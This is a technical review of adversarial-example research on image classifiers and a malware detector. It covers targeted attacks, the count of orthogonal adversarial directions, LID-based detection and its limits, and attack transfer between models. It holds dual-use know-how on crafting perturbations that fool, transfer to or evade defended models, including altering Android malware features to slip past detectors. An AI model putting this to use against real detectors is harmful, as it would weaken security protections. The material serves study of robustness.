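The remedy in the toy model is to ignore k and reduce t's lead directly. Goodfellow and colleagues had already remarked that in softmax regression a single perturbation usually can't align with the weight vectors of all the classes. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) uses this idea in an attack that treats the network as linear around the input, computes the best step against the correct class for each rival separately, and uses the whole perturbation budget on the rival with the largest effect. The paper predicts that FGSM will do worse because the cross-entropy gradient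 "does not take the most direct approach". *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) runs PGD on the difference between the correct class's score and each rival's in turn. An appendix adds a run against whichever rival currently scores highest, which is sometimes more efficient.

Rozsa and colleagues used class-directed perturbations in 2016 to produce more varied training images. Their hot/cold method works from the class scores just before the softmax. It assigns a positive number to the target class, a negative number to the correct class and zero to every other class, then propagates these values back through the network to get a direction in pixel space. A line search finds the shortest step along that direction that changes the predicted class. Because the other classes are assigned zero, their probabilities don't affect the direction.

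For one MNIST image of a 9, the raw loss gradient and the hot/cold direction towards the top-ranked rival both changed the classification to 4, with perturbations of almost equal length. Aiming at the second-ranked rival changed it to 2 and took a perturbation about a fifth longer. The method also reached much less likely classes. Rozsa and colleagues perturbed a goldfish photograph from the 1,000-class ImageNet collection towards the class that GoogLeNet ranked 13th among the rivals. GoogLeNet then classified the image as a box turtle.

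Rozsa and colleagues then fine-tuned MNIST networks on altered digits and tested them on 70,000 new ones. Without fine-tuning, the networks misclassified 64.21% of these. Fine-tuning on FGSM images reduced that to 31.06%, and fine-tuning on images aimed at all nine other classes, pushed 5% past the boundary, reduced it to 14.85%. This suggests that the FGSM direction is not a substitute for the others. The test favours the hot/cold method, though, because that method produced twelve of the fourteen kinds of altered digit. The researchers reported no inner products with the loss gradient, so their results show that many directions lead to an error, but not that any of them runs against the gradient.

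With 1,000 classes, running a long attack on every rival takes too much computation, so an attacker has to choose. Attackers usually choose the rivals with the highest scores, but a rival's starting score is an unreliable guide to how easily an attack can reach it. An experiment in the appendix of the 2014 paper gave an early hint of this. A CIFAR-10 network never classified pure noise as a truck or an airplane. When Goodfellow and colleagues added one gradient step towards "truck", the network classified the result as a truck every time, while a step towards "airplane" succeeded only 24.7% of the time.

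For linear scores, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) state in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* that the distance to a rival class's boundary is exactly the amount by which the rival's score trails, divided by the length of wᵢ − w_y. They call the numerator the distance to cover and the denominator the speed. In the first three-class model both speeds are 1, so k is the right target whether the rivals are ranked by score or by this ratio. In the second, k has a distance to cover of 1 and a speed of 1, while t has a distance to cover of 3 and a speed of 4, so ranking by score picks k but ranking by the ratio picks t.

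MALT (mesoscopic almost linearity targeting) applies that ratio to a neural network, using gradients at the original image in place of the weights. It computes the ratio for the 100 highest-scoring rivals and attacks the nine with the best ratios, using APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Melamed and colleagues compared MALT with AutoAttack, the standard combination of attacks for testing robust networks. AutoAttack targets the nine rivals with the highest scores. They show two ImageNet photographs on which AutoAttack failed and MALT succeeded, with targets that ranked 18th and 52nd by score.

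Such cases are rare. On a Swin-L network trained to resist attacks, 59.90% of 5,000 ImageNet test images survived AutoAttack and 59.84% survived MALT, a difference of three images. In the published version, Melamed and colleagues add a cleaner comparison, in which APGD attacked the nine highest-scoring incorrect classes and 59.94% of images survived. Better targeting therefore accounted for about five images. The choice of loss mattered more, since replacing APGD's default loss, which is built from score differences, with cross-entropy raised the survival rate to 60.52%, or 34 more images than survived MALT with its default loss. *Logit Margin Matters* offers one possible reason, that the gradient of cross-entropy nearly vanishes once the target class is far enough ahead, though that paper studied attacks meant to transfer to other models.

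The larger benefit is that MALT is faster. Melamed and colleagues count 1,900 passes through the network per image for MALT and 9,727 for AutoAttack. Their lemma also assumes a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean norm, whereas the tests limited its max norm. Under a max-norm limit, the linear model's speed is the 1-norm of the same difference.

*Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) picks a target for black-box attacks, where the attacker sees only the network's outputs and can't compute gradients. The attack starts without a target, and after a fixed number of iterations it targets whichever wrong class is then most probable. Switching at any point from 5 to 500 iterations gave indistinguishable results. The method still chooses by confidence, but it measures confidence at a point that has already moved towards an error. In the second toy model it could still choose k if the early steps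 happened to favour k.

### Two classes with a curved loss

The third model goes back to two classes and lets the score curve instead. With two classes, the answer changes when the loss reaches log 2, about 0.69. Suppose the loss at x is 0.1, which means the correct class has a probability of 0.905, and consider two directions at a right angle to each other. After a step of length s, the loss along them is

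A: 0.1 − 0.1s + 0.25s²

B: 0.1 + 0.2s − 0.2s²

Direction A has a negative inner product with the gradient. The loss along it falls to 0.09 at s = 0.2, returns to 0.1 at s = 0.4 and reaches 0.69 at s of about 1.75, where the answer becomes wrong. Direction B has a positive inner product. The loss along it peaks at 0.15 when s = 0.5 and is back at 0.1 when s = 1. The formula for B can't hold past s of about 1.37, because it would give a negative loss, which cross-entropy can't have. If the loss stays at 0.1 from s = 1 onwards, direction B never produces an error.

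In a curved model, the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient. The failure along B counts more against the linear view, because in both linear models a positive slope guaranteed eventual success. *Random Directional Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2019) illustrates a similar possibility with a drawing rather than a measurement. From one point in the drawing, a longer step along the gradient gives a lower loss than a shorter one, while a straight step in a different direction reaches a region of errors.

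Reversing the step along A works even better, because the loss is then 0.1 + 0.1s + 0.25s², which reaches 0.69 at s of about 1.35. With any quadratic loss, if a step against the gradient succeeds, the opposite step succeeds at a shorter length. The shortest adversarial perturbation of a two-class model with a purely quadratic loss therefore can't point against the gradient. In the second three-class model it does, even though none of that model's scores are curved.

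### Near-linearity at the distance of an attack

How much of this applies to a real network depends on how much its gradient changes between the image and the boundary. A proof in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives a useful limit on this change. Suppose a network's single output is a > 0 at the image, and its gradient there has length G. If the output were linear, it would reach zero at a distance of a/G. The proof uses a step twice that long, directly against the gradient, which would lower a linear output by 2a. If the gradient changes by no more than G/3 along the way, the output falls by at least 4a/3, to −a/3 or lower, so the class changes.

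The margin for error is large because the step follows the gradient. For a direction with cosine c, the same argument guarantees progress only while the gradient changes by less than c times its length. A typical random direction that satisfies the rule on MNIST has a cosine of 0.036, so the gradient would have to change by less than 3.6% over a very long step for the guarantee to apply. A network can be linear enough for FGSM to work and still be much too curved for the rule to hold in most of the directions the rule covers.

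Melamed and colleagues tried to measure how much the gradient changes along a path away from an image. They describe a ReLU network as exactly linear on a microscopic scale and strongly nonlinear on a macroscopic one. They claim that networks are almost linear on the "mesoscopic" scale in between, which is the usual distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. Their measure, α, is the length of the change in the gradient divided by the gradient's original length. They computed it at 100 points along a path from each test image, for the ImageNet Swin-L network with a max-norm limit of 4/255 and for a CIFAR-100 network with a limit of 8/255.

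The value of α stayed very small along random directions. It grew larger along the gradient, as small changes added up, and varied considerably between images. The average was nearly the same for both networks, although an ImageNet input has almost 50 times as many entries as the other network's input. Melamed and colleagues take this as support, because their definition requires α not to grow with the number of input entries. But two networks with different designs, data and limits are weak evidence of a trend.

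The two paths also differed in length. The random step moved every pixel by the full limit. The other step was the raw gradient, scaled until its largest entry reached the limit, so the other pixels changed less. The gradient step was therefore shorter in Euclidean length, yet α was larger along it. An FGSM step is longer than this gradient step.

In a second test, Melamed and colleagues compared the class scores on the way to an adversarial example with the straight lines predicted by the gradients at the original image. The scores stayed close to the lines for the images they show. For one of the images on which AutoAttack failed, the scores looked less linear, and they conjecture that this is why some images are hard to attack. If so, near-linearity fails for the images on which the choice of target matters most. All the networks were trained to resist attacks, and the paper leaves open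 whether that training affects linearity.

Their theorem covers the narrower case of two-layer networks with a smooth activation function, trained only in the first layer, on data that fill a linear subspace of the input space. In directions perpendicular to the data, the gradient changes little compared with its length. Training doesn't change the weights in those directions, so the near-linearity that the theorem establishes comes from their random starting values rather than from anything the network has learned.

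*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) points to experiments with a different outcome, in which ReLU classifiers became nearly flat around the data late in training and the bends in the function gathered near the decision boundaries. The gradient at an image in such a flat region is small and must change a lot before the boundary, so α would be large. The paper adds that small gradients make it harder for gradient-based attacks to find adversarial examples, even if some are nearby.

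## Counting orthogonal adversarial directions on MNIST

The three small models show which directions can lead to an error, but not how many do in a trained network. To count them, Tramèr and colleagues used their method, GAAS, to build orthogonal perturbations from the loss gradient at one image, then tested each one on the network.

### Sharing out the gradient

Let g be the loss gradient at the image, ε the Euclidean length of each perturbation and γ the rise in loss that would change the answer. In the linear approximation, a perturbation of length ε raises the loss by ε‖g‖ times its cosine with g. It therefore achieves the required rise if that cosine is at least

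α = γ / (ε‖g‖)

Lemma 1 of the 2017 paper shows that the largest number of orthogonal directions that can all meet this condition is 1/α² rounded down or d, the number of input entries, whichever is smaller.

The upper bound follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Take k orthonormal vectors (orthogonal and of length 1) whose cosines with g are c₁ to c_k. The part of g that lies along the i-th vector has length |cᵢ|‖g‖. These parts are at right angles to each other, so their squared lengths can't add up to more than the squared length of g:

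c₁² + c₂² + … + c_k² ≤ 1

If every cosine is at least α, the left side is at least kα², so k is at most 1/α².

To build a set that reaches the bound, start with k coordinate axes. The diagonal between them has a cosine of 1/√k with each axis. Now rotate the axes together until the diagonal points along g. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the axes become k orthonormal vectors that each have a cosine of 1/√k with the gradient. For g = (4, 2, 2, 1) and k = 4, one such set is

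(0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9)

(0.3, 0.9, −0.1, −0.3)

(0.3, −0.1, 0.9, −0.3)

(0.9, −0.3, −0.3, 0.1)

Each of the four directions has an inner product of 2.5 with g, half of g's length, so its cosine with g is 0.5. In the two-class linear model with weights (4, 2, 2, 1) and a lead of 3, the shortest successful step has length 0.6, and a step along any of the four directions succeeds at length 1.2.

Substituting for α gives the number of directions in general:

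k ≈ ε²‖g‖² / γ²

A step along the gradient must have length γ/‖g‖ to achieve the required rise in the loss. Dividing the perturbation budget by this length and squaring the result therefore gives the number of orthogonal adversarial directions, so doubling the budget quadruples the number.

The paper inverts the ratio for α, printing ε‖g‖/γ instead of γ/(ε‖g‖). It makes the same mistake in its explanation, where the number of directions grows with γ and shrinks as ε grows, but a larger budget ε can't leave fewer directions. The printed ratio also makes α greater than 1 whenever a step along the gradient more than achieves the required rise, and the lemma only allows α up to 1. The proof itself is sound. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) state the result correctly in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, with k orthogonal vectors of length ε that each have an inner product of at least ε‖g‖/√k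 with the gradient.

Nobody knows in advance how much the loss must rise to change a real network's answer, so Tramèr and colleagues tried several values of γ for each image and kept the set of perturbations that caused the most misclassifications. They used the linear approximation only to find candidates, and counted a candidate as successful if the network misclassified the perturbed image.

### Forty-four directions, all nearly perpendicular to the gradient

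They ran GAAS on two pairs of MNIST networks, one pair fully connected (every unit receives all the outputs of the layer before) and the other convolutional (small filters scan the image). In each pair, they built perturbations of Euclidean length 5 for a source network and then tried them on a target network with a different design.

| | Fully connected pair | Convolutional pair |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of directions that fool the source | 44.28 | 15.18 |
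| Mean number that also fool the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random points in the span that fool the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random points in the span that fool the target | 89% | 63% |
| Transfer rate of a single perturbation | 94% | 69% |

The most vulnerable images had more than 200 orthogonal adversarial directions on the fully connected source model. For the convolutional pair, only about one in seven of the directions found on the source model transferred to the target model.

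By the lemma, if 44 orthogonal directions have equal cosines with the gradient, each cosine is at most 1/√44, or about 0.15, so each direction is at least about 81 degrees from the gradient. At most about 2% of such a perturbation's squared length lies along the gradient. With 200 directions, the cosine is at most 0.07, roughly twice that of a typical random direction on MNIST. So a perturbation can succeed with very little alignment with the gradient, provided the alignment is positive and the step is long.

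A perturbation of length 5 is large for these networks. Spread evenly, it changes each of the 784 pixels by 0.18. In another experiment in the same paper, Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance along the adversarial direction from an image to the boundary of an undefended MNIST network, which averaged 1.64. If that network were a two-class linear model and every image were at the average distance, GAAS would find (5/1.64)², or about 9, directions. Under the same assumptions, finding 44 directions would require a distance of about 0.75.

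The two experiments may have used slightly different networks, and images very close to the boundary raise the average count much more than they lower the average distance. Having ten classes could also add directions, because a perturbation may reach the boundary of a different class than the gradient step does. Still, the gap is a reason not to read 44 as direct confirmation of the linear formula. Tramèr and colleagues took the success of GAAS as further evidence for the linear view. That success shows that the gradient at the image is a useful guide for choosing 44 directions at once, but a test of linearity would compare the number found for each image with the number the formula predicts.

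GAAS also cannot test whether a perturbation against the gradient succeeds, since every candidate has a positive inner product with the gradient. The gradient lies in the span of a full set of k vectors, because their squared cosines with it add up to 1. Any further direction orthogonal to all of them is therefore orthogonal to the gradient too. The linear approximation predicts no change in the loss along such directions, and GAAS does not test them. A network with a curved loss could have many more adversarial directions among them, so the average of 44 that GAAS found is not an upper limit for the network.

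### Could the random points run against the gradient?

The random points in the table do not clearly fill this gap. Each is a weighted sum of the orthogonal perturbations, rescaled to length 5. Tramèr and colleagues do not specify whether the weights could be negative, and the meaning of the 99% depends on that.

If positive and negative weights were equally likely, half of the points would have a negative inner product with the gradient. At least 49% of all the points would then have fooled the source network while pointing against its gradient, and at least 30% would have done so for the convolutional source. No two-class linear model could produce these results. If each of the 44 directions only just reached the boundary of such a model, about 16% of the random points would fool it.

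If all the weights were positive, the small individual cosines would add up, while the perpendicular parts of the perturbations would largely cancel. With weights whose sizes follow a bell curve, a random mixture would have a cosine of about 0.80 with the gradient, or an angle of 37 degrees. The mixtures would then be much closer to the gradient than any of the directions that make them up, and a success rate of 99% would show little more than that following the gradient works.

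The transfer rates suggest that the random points were made with positive weights. In the convolutional pair, 15% of the individual directions transferred, but 63% of the random points fooled the target. Points with mixed-sign weights would typically be about as far from the gradient as the individual directions, so they should transfer about as rarely. The 63% is much closer to the 69% for a single perturbation, as expected for points near the gradient. In their follow-up, Tramèr and colleagues write that adversarial perturbations "do not technically form a 'subspace'" and may form a cone instead. This isn't proof, but the 99% is probably not evidence that perturbations against the gradient succeed.

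### Clipping bends the right angles

The perturbations can also lose their orthogonality when pixel values are clipped. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so Tramèr and colleagues clipped any value outside that range to the nearest limit. Clipping changes the directions of different perturbations in different ways. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the construction on 100 MNIST images, no pair of GAAS vectors was still exactly orthogonal after clipping.

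MNIST makes this worse because most of its pixels are already at 0 or 1. A black pixel can only become lighter, so clipping removes every negative change to it. On an entirely black image, two independent random perturbations are nearly orthogonal before clipping. If their entries are Gaussian and small enough not to reach the upper limit, clipping reduces the angle between them to about 71 degrees, because the remaining changes are all positive.

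Paiton and colleagues conclude that the published dimensions rest on "ill-defined subspaces". The objection is fair for the number 44, because the perturbations it counts are no longer orthogonal after clipping. It weakens the broader finding less, since directions 71 degrees apart still differ substantially. Clipping also makes the perturbations shorter than 5, which makes errors harder to cause, so the count could be too high or too low. Paiton and colleagues used a method that keeps the directions orthogonal and respects the pixel limits, and found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of their MNIST images. But they used different networks, and their optimiser struggled on this dataset.

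### Why the other searches found fewer

Tramèr and colleagues tried two other ways to find orthogonal directions on MNIST, again for fully connected networks and perturbations of length at most 5.

| Search method | Directions on the source | Directions that transfer | Transfer rate of a single perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order approximation | 1.00 | 0.95 | 95% |
| Search within one linear piece | 2.58 | 0.45 | 17% |
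| GAAS | 44.28 | 24.87 | 94% |

The second-order method includes the Hessian H, so it could in principle exploit curvature that GAAS ignores. It finds the perturbation r that most increases g·r + ½ rᵀHr, where g is the gradient, removes that direction from g and H, and solves the reduced problem for the next one. With rectified linear units, the second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the researchers gave the source network smooth hyperbolic-tangent units. The entries of H were still small. The best perturbation pointed almost exactly along the gradient, and the best perturbation orthogonal to it did not fool the network.

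This happens because the squared cosines can sum to at most 1, so a first direction with a cosine of nearly 1 leaves almost none of the gradient for the others. GAAS avoids this by accepting a much worse first direction. A search that repeatedly takes the best remaining direction can therefore badly undercount, and may find only one direction when the network has more. The small Hessian entries support the linear view, but they describe the curvature only at the image, not at a distance of 5.

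The stricter search stays within the region around the image where the network is exactly linear, so convex optimisation can find perturbations there without approximation. Tramèr and colleagues required each perturbation to make the second-ranked class overtake the correct one and to be orthogonal to the earlier perturbations. They found at least one adversarial example for 93% of the test images and 47 orthogonal directions for the most vulnerable image. But for 70% of the images, none of the perturbations transferred.

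A footnote in the appendix is more informative about linearity than these averages. For one of the other fully connected designs, the search found no adversarial example within a length of 5 for any image, while the fast gradient method always found one. So with the second-ranked class as the target, the linear pieces containing the images had no errors, but the gradient at each image still led to errors beyond its piece. Any near-linearity the attack relied on must therefore have extended across many pieces.

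Tramèr and colleagues also needed a method for DREBIN, a collection of Android apps they used to train malware detectors. Each app is a list of 1,000 features that are either present or absent, so an attacker can't change one by a fraction. The researchers ranked the features by how strongly each affects the detector's answer and sorted the top ones into groups with no feature in common, so perturbations from different groups were orthogonal. With at most ten changed features per perturbation, 89% of the apps had at least one successful perturbation, and the average was 42, of which 22 transferred. Changing ten random features did not raise the error rate. The researchers did not check that the altered malware would still work, so some perturbations may not correspond to a usable program.

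### Hadamard matrices for the max norm

GAAS limits the Euclidean length of each perturbation, and the 2017 paper left the max-norm case open. The obvious approach is to divide the pixels into k blocks and have each perturbation follow the gradient's sign in one block and leave the other pixels unchanged. These perturbations are orthogonal, but each uses only 1/k of the pixels. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr and colleagues improve on this by a factor of √k, which is the best possible.

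They use a regular Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are orthogonal and all have the same sum, √k. For k = 4, the rows are

(−1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, 1), (1, 1, 1, −1)

The construction repeats one row until it covers all the pixels, multiplies each entry by the sign of the gradient at that pixel, and scales the result by ε. The perturbation follows the gradient's sign where the entry is +1 and opposes it where the entry is −1. Every pixel changes by the full ε, and different rows give orthogonal perturbations. Each perturbation follows the gradient's sign at three out of four pixels when k = 4, and at 55 out of 100 when k = 100.

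The construction fixes each row's alignment with the signs of the gradient, but its alignment with the gradient itself can vary. For g = (4, 2, 2, 1), the four rows have inner products of 1, 5, 5 and 7 with g. Their average is 4.5, which is the 1-norm of g divided by √4. If the gradient were (4, 1, 1, 1), the first row would have an inner product of −1. Shuffling the pixels at random guarantees only the right average. When the gradient is spread over many thousands of pixels, the individual values will rarely be far from that average.

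Tramèr and colleagues applied this to 500 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, with max-norm limits of 4, 10 and 16 on a scale of 256 and at most 100 directions per image. The standard Inception v3 network had over 50 orthogonal adversarial directions for 30% of the images. Large counts therefore also occur outside MNIST, but they can't be compared with the 44 found on MNIST because the norm and budget differ.

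They also tested a version of the network that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had earlier trained to resist single-step attacks. At limits of 10 and above, GAAS found no adversarial direction for about 80% of the images, and 90 or more for most of the others. Those 80% may still have adversarial directions, because GAAS starts from the gradient at the image, and this network had gradient masking, which makes that gradient a poor guide to nearby errors. The masking showed in a separate test with a limit of 16, where a single gradient-based step caused errors on 26.6% of images. When the researchers first took a small random step and computed the gradient there, with the same overall limit, the error rate rose to 64.8%.

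The same caution applies to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019), which uses the Hadamard construction to compare ensembles of networks. Its training method pushes the members' loss gradients to point in different directions, and the resulting ensemble had fewer orthogonal adversarial directions than an ordinary one. But averaging such gradients gives a shorter gradient, so the formula for k predicts this drop if the linear approximation holds. A search that didn't start from the ensemble's gradient would be a stronger test of whether the other directions had disappeared.

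### Dimension from the distances between neighbours

Ma and colleagues measured dimension in a way that doesn't involve the gradient. In an m-dimensional space, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2 to the power m, so the growth in volume gives the dimension. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) applies this to data, with the share of data points within a distance r taking the place of volume. If F(r) is that share and F′(r) its rate of growth, the dimension at distance r is

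LID(r) = r F′(r) / F(r)

and the local dimension is the limit as r shrinks to zero. When data fill a flat three-dimensional sheet evenly, for example, the value is 3, however many pixels the images have.

With finite data, Ma and colleagues estimate the limit from the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest neighbours. They average the logarithms of rᵢ/r_k and take the negative reciprocal of that average. Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of 1.7, while four at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5. A high value means the neighbours are about equally far away, which is typical of high-dimensional data.

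Ma and colleagues expected the estimates to be higher for adversarial examples because an attacker can change every pixel, while natural images vary in far fewer ways. The perturbation moves the image slightly off the thin surface that contains the data, and the perturbed image's neighbours then come from several such surfaces. The researchers computed the estimates from the activations in every layer of the network, using as few as 20 neighbours in random batches of 100 images, and trained a detector on them. The estimates were significantly higher for adversarial examples, especially in deeper layers. The detector generally did better than earlier ones on five attacks and three datasets.

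The neighbours are ordinary training images, however, so the estimate does not depend on how wide the adversarial region is, whereas GAAS at least tests the directions it counts.

The detector's performance also depended heavily on the attack. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested it on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a perturbation with a small Euclidean norm, and the elastic-net attack, which adds a penalty on the 1-norm. Both have a confidence setting that determines how far past the decision boundary the example must go. They trained each detector on the same attack and confidence setting used to test it, which should have made detection easy.

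On CIFAR-10 at the lowest confidence, the detector caught 89% of the Carlini–Wagner examples but only 43% of the elastic-net ones. Selecting the elastic-net examples by their 1-norm alone raised their detection rate to 65%. After training on a mixture of five confidence levels, the detector caught less than 45% of the examples from each attack on both datasets.

Lu and colleagues also tested the detector on adversarial examples made for a different network. Some of the low detection rates are misleading. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged only 1% of the low-confidence Carlini–Wagner examples, but the target network classified 96% of them correctly, so there was little to detect. The high-confidence elastic-net examples on MNIST are a fairer test because the target network classified fewer than 2% of them correctly. The detector caught only 31% of these.

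The estimates have some value. In the tests on a single network, the detector's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random adversarial example above a random non-adversarial one) ranged from 73% to 99%, compared with 50% for guessing. But detection of the Carlini–Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 fell from 89% to 43% as the attack's confidence setting rose from 0 to 20. A higher setting mainly requires the attack to go further past the boundary, which need not change the number of adversarial directions at the original image.

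## Which perturbations carry over to another model

More than half of the orthogonal directions that GAAS found on one fully connected MNIST network also fooled a second network not used in the search. Attackers exploit this transfer by building a perturbation on their own source model and using it against a target whose internals they can't see. Whether the attack works depends on how close the target's decision boundary is to the source's, a distance that Tramèr and colleagues measured.

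### Two distances along one line

Take an image x and a direction d of length 1. The minimum distance from x to the boundary of a model f is the shortest step along d that changes the model's answer:

D(f) = the smallest t > 0 at which f(x + td) ≠ f(x)

The inter-boundary distance between two models is |D(f₁) − D(f₂)|, with both distances measured along the same d. If the source's boundary is 1.6 away and the target's is 1.9 away, the inter-boundary distance is 0.3. A step of 1.7 fools only the source, while a step of 2 fools both, provided neither answer has changed back by then.

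The researchers measured along three directions from each test image. The legitimate direction points to the nearest test image of another class, and the adversarial direction points to an adversarial example built for the source model. The "random" direction points to an image of uniform noise that the source model puts in another class. They took these measurements for logistic regression, a support vector machine and a fully connected network, on MNIST and DREBIN.

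The source's boundary was closest in the adversarial direction and farthest in the random one. For most pairs of models, the inter-boundary distance was smaller than the minimum distance in all three directions. With logistic regression as the source, for example, the boundary was about 4 away in the legitimate direction, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 from it. The main exception was the support vector machine as a source, which had a much larger inter-boundary distance in the adversarial direction. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to their having built it from separate classifiers, one for each digit against all the others.

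They conclude that the boundaries are close in "arbitrary" directions, but their random directions are less varied than that suggests. Most MNIST pixels are at 0 or 1, so a step towards a noise image can only move them inwards. If every pixel is at 0 or 1, two such directions typically have a cosine of 0.75 with each other, and each is about 30 degrees from the direction towards uniform grey. The experiment therefore adds roughly one more direction per image rather than sampling all 784 dimensions.

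Tramèr and colleagues then replaced the target with an adversarially trained network. The average gap between the two models' boundaries in the adversarial direction grew from 0.32 to 0.63. The source's boundary was 1.64 from the input on average. Together these distances total 2.27, less than half the perturbation's length of 5, so a typical perturbation crosses both boundaries. The researchers infer that adversarial training caused gradient masking but barely moved the boundary, so a perturbation built on an undefended model still worked.

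This result depends on the large budget. With a length of 2.1, based on the same averages, a typical perturbation would cross the undefended target's boundary, at 1.96, but not the trained one's. The result also concerns the early form of adversarial training that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, so it is weak evidence about networks trained on stronger attacks.

### A step along the difference between class means

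To explain why boundaries are close together, Tramèr and colleagues looked for a perturbation that depends only on the data. Let the two classes have labels y = +1 and y = −1, and let δ be half the difference between their average images. The perturbation is

r = −εy δ/‖δ‖

The perturbation r moves each image a distance ε in the direction from its own class's average to the other class's average. Because r is the same for every image in a class, it is an early example of a perturbation shared across inputs.

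Linear classifiers are vulnerable to a perturbation along r, the direction from the mean of an image's class to the mean of the other class. Let f(x) = w·x + b, where the sign of f gives the predicted class. Let y = ±1 be the true class, and let δ be half the difference between the class means (positive minus negative). If the two classes are equally common, b cancels and the average of y f(x) over the data is w·δ. Each unit of length along r lowers y f(x) by w·δ/‖δ‖. If w·δ is positive, the average step to the boundary is therefore ‖δ‖, or half the distance between the class means, whatever the weights are. (Misclassified images count as negative steps.) Tilting the boundary, as Tanay and Griffin describe, shortens the shortest perturbation but leaves this average unchanged, so any two accurate linear models share this weakness.

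A neural network can be written in the same form, f(x) = w·φ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the list of numbers that reaches the last layer. Let δ_φ be half the difference between the class averages of φ(x), and let Δ be the cosine between w and δ_φ. The shift r in pixel space changes the features by

φ(x + r) − φ(x) = αδ_φ + βδ_φ^⊥

where δ_φ^⊥ is at a right angle to δ_φ and has the same length. Theorem 2 of the paper assumes that Δ is much larger than the model's error rate and that, on average over the data,

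−yα ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ)|β|

It concludes that the shifted images fool the model with a probability above zero. The condition is that the pixel shift moves the features towards the other class by at least half the distance between the class averages, and far enough to make up for any sideways movement that helps the correct class. Tramèr and colleagues call a feature map φ that meets this condition pseudo-linear.

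The factor in front of |β| is too small. The proof uses 1 − Δ as the upper limit on the cosine between w and δ_φ^⊥, but by Pythagoras the cosine can be as large as √(1 − Δ²). If Δ is 0.6, the limit is 0.8 instead of 0.4. The error makes no difference for a linear model, where β is zero. For the other three models in the experiment, the corrected factor is between 1.8 and 2.9 times the printed one, so a model that met the printed condition might fail the corrected one.

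The experiment used MNIST 3s and 7s and a shift of Euclidean length 4. The altered digits stayed easy to read, though some had a faint trace of the other digit.

| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | Δ | Met the printed condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
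| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

The convolutional network had the highest Δ but was the most robust, because its features didn't preserve the direction of the shift well enough. It still misclassified 24% of the shifted digits, although the theorem doesn't guarantee any errors for it. These measured error rates are better evidence of a shared direction than the theorem, which only guarantees some errors.

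With all ten digits and a max-norm limit of 0.3, shifts between pairs of class averages reduced the linear model's accuracy to 2% and the convolutional model's to 66%. On DREBIN, changing an average of fewer than ten of the 1,000 features reduced the linear model's accuracy to 65% and the network's to 72%.

The class-mean direction can also explain part of why ordinary gradient attacks transfer. Suppose the weight vectors of two linear models each have a cosine of 0.55 with that direction, and their remaining components are orthogonal to each other. The two weight vectors then have a cosine of about 0.3 with each other, roughly eight times what is typical for two random directions in MNIST's input space.

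### Two vulnerable models that need different perturbations

Tramèr and colleagues constructed a case in which accurate models do not share their weaknesses. If such models always did, no model could resist transferred attacks without also resisting direct ones. On ordinary images of 3s and 7s, gradient steps of length 4 transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. The researchers then marked two centre pixels, a and b, in every image and allowed them to be negative. They gave the two pixels opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) pattern.

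Suppose the marked pixels a and b are always 1 or −1 and the two arrangements in each class are equally common. Any weighted sum ua + vb then averages zero in each class, so a linear model can't use the marks and has to rely on the strokes. A quadratic model can use the product ab, which is −1 for every 3 and 1 for every 7.

A gradient step that changes the strokes fools the linear model, and changing the sign of one marked pixel fools the quadratic model. The paper describes changing the signs of both marked pixels, but that would leave their product unchanged. In the experiment, neither model's perturbation fooled the other model.

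The product also gives a simple case in which following the gradient fails. For a 7 with a = b = 1 and a model that uses only ab, the loss gradient points along (−1, −1). A step in that direction subtracts s from each pixel and makes the product (1 − s)². This is never negative, so no such step changes the model's answer to 3. Subtracting slightly more than 1 from a single pixel does change it to 3, although that perturbation's cosine with the gradient is only 0.71.

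Tramèr and colleagues note that an attacker can fool both models by adding the two perturbations. So the models share some adversarial perturbations, even though the perturbation made for each model does not fool the other. In the linear approximation, if the two perturbations are orthogonal and have lengths d₁ and d₂, their sum has length √(d₁² + d₂²).

For two-class linear models, the half-spaces of successful directions overlap unless the models' weights point in exactly opposite directions. An overlap is not enough for transfer, because the attacker sees only the source model and has to choose a perturbation that happens to be in the overlap. This weakens the argument that larger adversarial subspaces make transfer more likely because they are more likely to intersect.

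### Alignment between two models' gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much of an attack's effect carries over when the attacker follows the source's gradient. Let g be the source's loss gradient at x and h the target's. Under a Euclidean budget, the attacker takes the step εg/‖g‖. In the linear approximation, the target's loss rises by

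ε(g·h)/‖g‖ = ε‖h‖ × (cosine between g and h)

An attacker who could compute the target's gradient h would step along it instead and raise the target's loss by ε‖h‖. The transferred attack therefore raises the loss by that amount times the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients.

Suppose g = (4, 2, 2, 1), as in the earlier examples, and h = (4, −2, 2, 1). Both have length 5 and their cosine is 0.68, so the transferred step is 68% as effective as a direct one. Under the max norm, the step along the sign of g raises the target's loss by 5ε, while the best possible rise is 9ε, so the transferred step is 56% as effective as a direct one.

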